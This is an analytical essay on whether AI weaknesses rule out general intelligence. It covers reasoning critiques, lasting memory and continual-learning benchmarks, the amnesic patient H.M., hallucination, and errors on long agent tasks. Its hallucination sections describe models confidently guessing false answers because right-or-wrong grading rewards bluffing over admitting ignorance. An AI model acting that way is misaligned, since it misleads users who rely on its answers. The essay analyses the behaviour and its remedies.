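The reliability of the cause test depended on the evidence behind it. OpenAI changed two settings and measured the result, and its diagnosis held up. Kambhampati and colleagues attributed planning failures to what they thought language models lack, but models of broadly the same kind later learned to plan. The breadth test assesses how much a weakness matters, so it gave no forecast that later events could confirm or refute. By that test, three of the weaknesses were serious, and two of those have largely gone.

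Four cases are too few to rank the tests, and these are not a random sample, since they are famous partly because later models overturned them.

 

Hindsight also influenced the verdicts, because it is easier to see which evidence mattered once the outcome is known. Developers also put effort into weaknesses that public benchmarks measure, so those probably disappear faster than weaknesses nobody measures.

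### What the record does and doesn't justify

Chen and colleagues argue that a hypothesis is not a good theory if it keeps being revised after each AI success to predict failure just beyond what AI has achieved. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces this habit back to chess, which was seen as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and which mattered much less afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss a skill as mechanical once a machine has it, in order to keep humans distinct.

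The complaint fits some critics better than others. Chollet set out his test in advance, saying in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Making a new ARC benchmark after each success follows from that test. The designers may one day run out of such tasks, and by his test AGI would then have arrived. Someone who says only that models "don't really reason", without saying what a reasoning model would do, has made a claim that no result could count against.

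Marcus points out that enthusiasts have been wrong too, since their predictions of AGI from o3 and then from GPT-5 failed. He, Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that developers train on benchmarks or close imitations of them, and that the resulting models do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. Better scores alone wouldn't resolve this objection. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, a sign that they weren't using it, and became unstable after small changes to the questions. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell similarly notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

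Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks and ARC Prize's unpublished games were new problems, which addresses the concern that models had memorised the answers. They don't show how a model copes when the goal is vague, the rules change or nobody can check the answer. The Navier–Stokes proof wasn't a benchmark task, but mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check. The evidence from late 2026 is strong enough to reject the general claim that language models can't reason. A critic can still claim that they reason unreliably where nothing checks the answer, but would have to support that with failures in such work, because the puzzle results no longer support it.

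## Does the lack of lasting memory and learning rule out general intelligence?

A new employee usually does a job badly in the first week and well a year later. A language model doesn't improve in this way, because its weights stop changing when training ends. Many critics consider this the most serious weakness left. Learning a job by doing it is a large part of what an ordinary adult can do, and general intelligence here means broad ability at about that level.

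Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, compares two colleagues with equally long careers, one who joined the team yesterday and one who has been there for ten years. The newcomer needs far more explanation before starting a task and more time to ask questions, entirely because of what the veteran remembers. A model without any added memory starts every conversation in the newcomer's position.

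Several prominent researchers see the lack of lasting memory or learning as an obstacle to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that storing long-term memories was "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to AGI. That month Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning. According to Khoja and Hiscott, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had named memory as a key missing capability in August. They also cite LeCun, whose concern was instead the models' grasp of the physical world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less worried about memory. He said in August 2025 that models already learn within their context, and that developers could train them to do it better or even update their weights during use.

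### Three abilities under one name

Continual learning means keeping and building on what is learned after training, across days and tasks. People use the phrase for at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others:

- **Remembering facts across sessions.** A bookkeeping assistant recalls on Friday that a client asked on Monday for invoices in euros.
- **Learning skills from experience.** After fifty audits, the assistant spots errors that it would have missed in the first five.
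- **Updating without losing old knowledge.** It learns this year's tax rules and can still correct a return from last year.

The 2025 essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. Its example of missing storage is a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A log of every watering would solve that problem, but a robot with a perfect log might still not learn to stop overwatering the cactus.

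*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, has a formula that helps to locate the disagreement. A system consists of its weights θ and its stored state s, which is everything the harness keeps outside the weights, such as notes. After some experience e, an update rule U changes them:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

In an ordinary product, θ′ equals θ and only s changes. People who say AI doesn't learn on the job usually mean θ, while people who say it does mean s.

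### What stands in for lasting memory

The simplest substitute for lasting memory is to keep the whole history in the context window, which becomes expensive, or a summary of it, which loses details. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them in its next session. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork have routines for this that store memories and "skills", which are written instructions the agent can load for similar tasks. The agent has some choice over what to keep.

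When the notes no longer fit in the context window, the harness has to select some of them. Retrieval software turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the current question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the window.

Searching by similar meaning can miss the relevant memory, though. Second Thoughts gives the example of planning for a cable technician's visit. The useful memory is that the last technician had trouble parking, but a search for "technician" could just as easily return that person's name. A store that only adds entries also has the problem of keeping both "do X" and "X is done" permanently. Agents that can edit their own files have solved this second problem, but not the problem of finding relevant memories.

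The remaining substitutes do change weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones unchanged. In a common design, developers correct a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights by adding the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. They then train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. In test-time training, the system adjusts some of its weights while it works by training on the material it is given, for example by predicting the next part of a document. This is lasting learning only if the system keeps the changes afterwards.

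### What systems learned in 2026

A high score on a hard task doesn't show that a system learned anything, since it may have been good at the task from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its history and once from a fresh start on every problem. They reported the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

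gain = (score with history − score from fresh start) / (maximum score − score from fresh start)

A system that averages 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the designers rename the tables and reformat some columns, so part of what the system has learned is no longer true.

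The best result was a gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. (Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard gives the same system 24.1%.) Systems built to manage memory mostly did worse. One of them, ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at twice the cost. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback.

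*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 tasks in each of five fields, ordered so that later tasks could draw on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the model received feedback and could write or revise skills for later use. Models scored higher when they worked through the tasks in order than when they started afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, or 13 if failed outputs count. The written skills added little, however. In the two models and three fields where Guan and colleagues compared them, the average score was 0.47 from a fresh start and 0.57 with either the plain history or a skill library.

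In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and another started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with a history led by an average of 24 points out of 100, partly because the fresh copies often hadn't submitted anything yet and so scored zero. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and the copy with a history was still ahead for only two of the five agents. Experience makes people faster too, but someone with years in a trade can also do things that a beginner couldn't do however long they took, and there was little sign of that here.

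*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison with people. It contains 20 text games with new and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Players had five attempts at most games and ten at each of the five hardest. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. In this table, "improvement" is a player's score on late attempts minus their score on early ones, in points on a common scale.

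| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, keeping nothing between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher peaks than any agent. That is a demanding standard, because it compares the agents with the best of two dozen students, who could be a different person in each game. Opus 5.5 and Astra both beat the average of the top five students. Li and colleagues chose those five for their high peaks, so the typical student's peak must have been lower. Over a handful of attempts at a text game, then, the leading systems learn at least as well as an ordinary adult, with no change to their weights.

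That result is hard to reconcile with the apparently low scores in *Continual Learning Exam*. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 ladders, each made up of five assignments in one job. In one ladder, an engineer compares two versions of a processor core, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes the notice to customers. Claude Opus 5, the best system tested, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23% of the ladders, even with feedback and a second try.

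The scoring makes this look worse than it is, because a system that fails one level automatically fails all the levels above it. A system with an 80% chance of passing each level would pass only 54% of them on average and finish a third of the ladders. As the paper acknowledges, no one ran the same systems with their memories wiped between tasks, so the score doesn't show how much of the failure comes from poor learning and how much from the difficulty of the work.

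### A larger frozen model is still frozen

On the scaling test, the early evidence seemed to show no improvement, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The essay *Continual Learning* concluded that nobody could forecast an ability with no trend to extrapolate. The zeros were partly due to the scoring, which gave no credit for external aids. Scaling could never have raised that score, because frozen weights store nothing new, whatever the model's size.

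Newer models are better at learning from a stored record. With the same harness in the Learn2Play games, GPT-5 Mini improved by 9 points between its early and late attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol by 15 and Astra by 24. These models differ in training as well as size. The trend also isn't smooth, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the older and cheaper Sonnet 4.6 on Asawa and colleagues' tasks.

### Where notes fail

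Notes meet the conditions for a tool that should count in a system's favour, since they are general-purpose and the system writes them itself. The 2026 results show that notes do much of what memory would do over a few hours, but also show some ways in which they go wrong.

A system that keeps notes can write down a firm rule based on little evidence. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, one method added an instruction to its own prompt to avoid many untried combinations, including one that would have worked. Systems often did better when they kept the raw record instead of lessons drawn from it, because they could go back to the evidence when a lesson turned out to be wrong.

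A note can also record what worked without recording why. Some systems kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed. When the characters and layout changed between attempts but the hidden rule stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per attempt instead of 4.9. Opus 5's improvement per attempt fell only from 4.1 to 3.5, so this failure is already much smaller in stronger models.

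However, the raw record can eventually outgrow the model's context window. If an agent adds 100,000 tokens to its record each working day, it will have 25 million after 250 days, and a window of a million tokens will hold 4% of them. The agent's performance then depends on choosing the right 4%, or on writing summaries that don't become false rules. None of the five benchmarks runs long enough to reach that point. The longest run in the professional exam took about 102 hours of working time, and Asawa and colleagues' sequences have only tens of problems each.

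### Which work depends on it

Keeping the history between tasks gives an AI a form of memory, and the resulting improvement shows how much the lack of memory matters. In Guan and colleagues' tests, this helped in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, though by very different amounts. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the score rose by 0.235 in healthcare and by 0.005 in office work. The weakness is therefore broad, but it matters little when each task includes all the information needed.

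Real jobs also differ in how much they depend on lasting memory. A translator who receives a document and a glossary can do most of the work without remembering last month, while a project manager, teacher or family doctor relies on months of accumulated detail in almost every conversation. No survey of jobs seems to measure this dependence directly, so any claim that memory affects "most" work is an estimate. Still, few of the other weaknesses critics list would affect as many jobs.

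### Why the weights stay frozen

AI models lack lasting memory and learning partly because providers choose to serve the same weights to all their customers. Separate weights for each customer would cost more to run, and providers would have to check repeatedly that each changed model was still safe and accurate.

The other part is an unsolved training problem. A neural network stores what it learns in shared weights, so new learning can overwrite old learning. Researchers described this in 1989, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show how it happens. Given two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the network answers

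w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A network with two weights multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the results. Its first task is to answer 5 to the input (1, 0), and training sets the weights to (5, 0). Its second task is to answer 3 to the input (1, 1), but it currently answers 5. The usual training method splits the correction of 2 equally between the weights, because both input numbers are 1, and arrives at (4, −1). The second answer is now right, but the first has fallen from 5 to 4. Weights of (5, −2) would get both answers right, and training on the two tasks in alternation would have found them.

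Alternating in this way is called replay, and it requires keeping the old examples. Other methods developed around 2016 penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or add new weights for each new task. All of these methods have to trade off stability (keeping what the network knows) against plasticity (learning what is new).

Storing memory outside the weights doesn't remove the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Asawa and colleagues measured stability by how well a system did on the first problem after conditions changed, and plasticity by how fast it improved after that. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at carrying lessons over but adapted more slowly. With its full history in context, it adapted quickly but carried over less.

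All five benchmarks kept the models' weights fixed, so they provide no evidence on whether updating the weights would work better than keeping notes. Updates can also cause subtler problems than forgetting. After further training on new facts, models that had learned "A is B" couldn't answer questions that needed "B is A", a failure called the reversal curse. None of these problems is specific to the transformer design, and Khoja and Hiscott's guess that memory needs a breakthrough but not a new paradigm still seems reasonable.

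The verdicts differ for the three abilities.

| Test | Remembering facts | Learning skills | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Shortfall: newer models make better use of records | Shortfall over hours, unknown over months | Possible disqualifier: size makes no difference |
| Tools | Shortfall: notes and search do most of the work | Mostly a shortfall, but notes can mislead | No verdict: notes leave the weights alone |
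| Breadth | Serious: most long-running work needs it | Serious for the same reason | Serious only if notes can't do the job |
| Cause | Shortfall: mainly a matter of settings | Unclear: settings and training both contribute | Shortfall: an unsolved training problem, not a limit of the design |

### Henry Molaison

People with amnesia are a good test of whether general intelligence requires lasting memory. In 1953 the surgeon William Beecher Scoville operated on both of Henry Molaison's medial temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could no longer turn short-term memories into lasting ones. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. He couldn't recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

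His IQ stayed above the population average of 100. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives it as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* reports a similar result in seven later patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. Their average IQ was 105, and they had no problems in any cognitive domain except memory.

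Almost everyone would agree that these people have general intelligence, so under the same-standard rule, failing to form new lasting memories can't rule it out in a machine.

One reply is that IQ tests are poorly suited to detecting this kind of damage. Their questions take seconds or minutes, and almost none depend on remembering what happened last week. In daily life, Molaison's memory loss was so severe that he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a 24-year-old man with a verbal IQ of 116 who had to give up his PhD because of his memory. So a person can have a normal IQ and still be unable to do much of the work that adults do, which matters a great deal if AGI is defined by the ability to do such work.

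Critics also point out that Molaison had 27 years of ordinary learning before he lost his memory, but this doesn't distinguish him from a language model, which also learns a huge amount before its weights are frozen. The objection is even weaker for a patient known as KA, who suffered a severe lack of oxygen at birth and had complained of poor memory since childhood. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* gives his IQ as 97 and his score on a comparable memory scale as 53. He evidently acquired an ordinary adult's abilities without ever having an ordinary memory.

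A better objection is that neither man had stopped learning altogether. Molaison picked up new motor skills with practice and learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. KA must have learned to speak, read and reason after his injury. Their cases show that general intelligence doesn't require a good memory for events and new facts, but not that it is possible without any lasting learning. There may be no human case that shows this.

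Molaison's impairment also differs from a model's. He could learn by practice but couldn't retain what someone had told him a minute earlier. A model with notes can retain what someone told it last month, and a very large context window holds far more than his 30 seconds of memory, but practice doesn't change the model's weights. Its skills improve only as far as it can put them into words or keep the record of its attempts. That is probably enough for bookkeeping or database work, but it is much less clear whether it is enough for work that people learn mainly by feel, such as negotiating or judging a patient's mood.

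The answer depends on which definition of AGI one has in mind:

- On Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system without lasting storage isn't AGI, but Molaison would also fall short of it.
- On Chollet's definition, what matters is how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. The Learn2Play results suggest that leading systems can match ordinary people at this over a few attempts, at least in text games.
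- On Brockman's definition, the question is how much computer-based work depends on months of accumulated experience, and whether notes can carry it.

If general intelligence means broad ability at the level of an ordinary adult, frozen weights alone are only a narrow shortfall, because the whole system may still be able to learn. Being unable to get better at a job over months would be a much stronger reason to rule out general intelligence, since nearly every working adult can improve in this way. The 2026 benchmarks are too short to show whether current systems can. Finding out would take something like a six-month trial in one real job, comparing the system with a copy whose memory is reset every morning and with a human newcomer doing the same work.

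## Do false answers and errors on long tasks rule out general intelligence?

An assistant with a perfect memory would still be a liability if it invented a tax rule, or made a mistake at step 40 of a long job and carried on. In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis said that AI systems were strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others, and that an AGI should behave consistently across all cognitive tasks. People don't meet that standard either. If general intelligence means broad ability at about the level of a human adult, whether a system falls below that level depends on how often it goes wrong and in what way.

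### Why models make things up

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Many critics say such errors are built into next-word prediction. A model learns which text is likely, and a false birthday looks as plausible as a true one. Kalai and colleagues accept that the errors begin in pre-training but don't think they have to persist through the later stages of training.

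Their argument about pre-training treats the model as a judge of true and false statements. The judge calls a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would make a good judge, so if the judge is often wrong, the model must often produce falsehoods. For a model that has only been pre-trained,

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

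V is the number of acceptable responses to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pre-training tends to make it small. (A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain.) A question about someone's birthday has two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. If the judge is wrong about 20% of an even mix of true and false birthdays, a well-calibrated model will get at least 39% of birthdays wrong.

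A simpler estimate uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who realised that if a sample contains many things seen only once, many others are probably missing from it.

Cleaning the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes the data contain no errors. The proof covers any system that learns to match the distribution of text, not only systems that predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues point out that people produce one word at a time too.

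The bound applies only to well-calibrated models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would predict text badly, but a finished assistant doesn't need to predict it well. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only in models trained only to predict text. Mohsin and colleagues call them inevitable in every model, but their proofs mostly ignore the option of declining to answer.

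### Why later training doesn't fix it

Developers could use later training to teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

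The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

Measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. But grading may not be the only cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also describes research on models trained on human ratings, which found that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

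### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing directly. It consists of 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

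A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out how the model did per 100 questions. These figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
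| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |

All of these models first learned to predict text, so next-word prediction can't explain why one guesses on 4% of the questions it misses and another on 59%. Most of the difference must come from later training or from the trade-offs that developers chose.

A model could score 0% by declining every question, so a low rate is not impressive in itself. But Argon was right on 96% of the questions it answered. Declining questions at random would not have made it more accurate on the rest, so Argon evidently has some sense of what it knows.

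### Does admitting ignorance cost right answers?

Declining to answer when unsure probably lowers the number of questions a model gets right. The most accurate models got 66% to 68% of the questions right, and Carbon got 58%. Part of that gap might come from questions that Carbon declined but could have answered correctly.

Google's models show how an AI can give up some right answers to avoid many wrong ones. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of questions right on the first version of the test and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the later model got 50% right on the same version and gave wrong answers to 15% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore gave about 33 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones. The real loss of right answers may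 have been larger, because a newer model would normally be expected to know more. On the current version, Carbon then got ten more questions right than Argon and only about three more wrong.

On the first version, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon but also about 11 more wrong ones, so their net scores were almost equal (43 for Astra and 42 for Argon). Astra is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it can in a hospital, where Argon would be better.

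Artificial Analysis has since changed the incentive in its overall index, which companies like to advertise. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for 5%. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and rarely guesses at the other 400, one more right answer raises its accuracy by 0.1 points and its index score by 0.01. One more wrong answer raises its hallucination rate by 0.25 points and lowers its index score by 0.0125. Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score only when it is more than about 56% sure, whereas under right-or-wrong grading guessing always does.

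Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% when it launched GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to archived copies of the announcement cited in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis reported 50% for the same model because it used hard questions and counted only the ones that Astra missed.

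### The four tests on false answers

The scaling test gives a mixed result. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leading models of October 2026 gave two to four right answers for every wrong one, and Google's gave far more, so models are making fewer false statements as they learn more facts. Their tendency to guess hasn't fallen in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the overall index, but its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

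Search removes many false answers, as it would for a person. But Kalai and colleagues warn that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a model for guessing when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help with mistakes about the question itself. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

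The damage a false answer does depends on whether anyone checks it. A program that doesn't run wastes a few minutes, but an invented court case can end up in a legal brief. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives a document no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. By that standard, a system that makes a few false statements can be useless to lawyers and still be excellent at programming.

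The cause test gives the clearest answer. Developers have cut guessing to 4% without abandoning language models, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture. Khoja and Hiscott made a similar argument in 2025 from SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of them, while Anthropic's Claude models came close to human rates. A year later, on a different test, Google's models guessed least and Anthropic's were among those that guessed a lot. If the architecture caused the guessing, the companies' relative results would be unlikely to change like that.

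### How small errors add up

Even a reliable agent can fail at a long task, such as solving a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle, because it has many chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the success rate rises to about 90%.

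| Number of steps | 1 error per 100 steps, no repairs | The same, with nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can work about ten times as long, with the same chance of failure, than if it repaired none. An agent that makes one error every 100 steps would have to repair about 999 of every 1,000 errors to have a 90% chance of finishing a 10,000-step task. People also make more than one error in 10,000 steps, and they still finish long projects. They reread and test their work, sleep on problems and ask colleagues, so an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes may matter more than how rarely it makes them.

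### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, using the method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires specialists with an average of about five years' experience and times them on more than 100 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

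A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is, and the agent may finish it in much less time. That horizon also doesn't mean the agent can do whatever a person does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. Most office work is messier and depends on context that an outsider wouldn't have.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author had recently forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. The Opus 4.6 estimate is rough because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, though its author expects the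 pace to slow.

METR's measurements have since reached their upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its tasks as nearly saturated. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

The 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% one, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to give an agent without reviewing it. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for an employee. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects reliability at that level to improve along a similar trend, but nobody has measured it. Complaints that agents are unreliable are mostly about this range.

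### Slips or missing skills?

METR's results suggest that the simple compounding of random slips doesn't explain most failures. If GPT-5 failed two-hour tasks because of random slips, each attempt would be like a coin toss. In six attempts, it would always succeed on about 1.6% of the tasks and always fail on another 1.6%. Instead, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about another third.

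On the third of the tasks that it always failed, GPT-5 probably lacked a skill or misunderstood something in the same way every time, though a few of the tasks may also have been faulty. Running it again or asking it to be more careful probably wouldn't have helped. Better checking might have helped on the third where its results varied. A critic who sees an agent fail a long task once can't tell which kind of failure it was.

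The specialists also failed some tasks. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. METR calculates a task's length from the times of the people who succeeded, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the agent is half as reliable as a specialist. An ordinary adult with no training in programming would fail nearly all of these tasks, so a short horizon in software is weak evidence against general intelligence at an ordinary adult's level.

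### Agents that run for days

Evidence about longer runs is thin. 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (October 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon could work continuously on complex engineering tasks for several days, and could find, confirm and fix security flaws in software by itself. The article doesn't include a success rate. Running for days is also different from completing work that takes a person days, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

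The professional exam described in the previous section included a run of about 102 hours, but its scoring doesn't show whether the agent's work got worse as the run went on.

### Was it the model or the harness?

Better models and better harnesses have both helped. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin when both used the same harness, so that gain came from the model. A harness that managed context better then raised Astra's score to 99.9%.

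Other results suggest that the models themselves make a difference. When Artificial Analysis tested both models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini 4 Argon scored 57%, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer Willison reports that Astra scored 96.3% on an OpenAI test that hides eight items in texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. Losing track of earlier text used to be an obvious reason for agents to go wrong on long tasks. This result removes only part of that problem, because finding an item is easier than remembering to use it. Newer models also aren't always better. In the same Codex harness, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better at coding than GPT-6 Astra.

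METR's trend can't settle the question, because METR picks a suitable harness for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. Its time horizons show what the best available combination of model and harness could do.

| Test | False answers | Errors on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Unclear: newer models know more but don't reliably guess less | Shortfall: horizons have grown quickly |
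| Tools | Shortfall where the model can look up or work out the answer | Shortfall where the agent lost information, unclear where it lacks a skill |
| Breadth | Serious wherever nobody checks the facts | Serious: most jobs include long tasks |
| Cause | Shortfall: later training and grading explain most of the guessing | Probably a shortfall: changes to settings and training have both helped |

### Which errors would be disqualifying?

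Under the same-standard rule, the consistency Hassabis demands must be set at a level that ordinary adults reach. An overall error rate won't work as the standard, because it depends so heavily on the questions. An ordinary adult would get very few of the AA-Omniscience questions right, though Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have tested any adults on them. But adults can usually say that they don't know. A fair comparison would therefore measure how often people and models invent an answer when they don't know, with the same instructions and the same penalty for being wrong.

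The kind of error matters as well. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. An agent can catch a calculation error by checking its work. If it has misunderstood the goal, its checks will confirm progress towards the wrong thing, so the repairs in the compounding example never happen. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had described that earlier model as much better at understanding what users intend. Mowshowitz is one reviewer, though he says that most feedback was negative. If he is right, the ability got worse from one version to the next, which suggests a problem with training.

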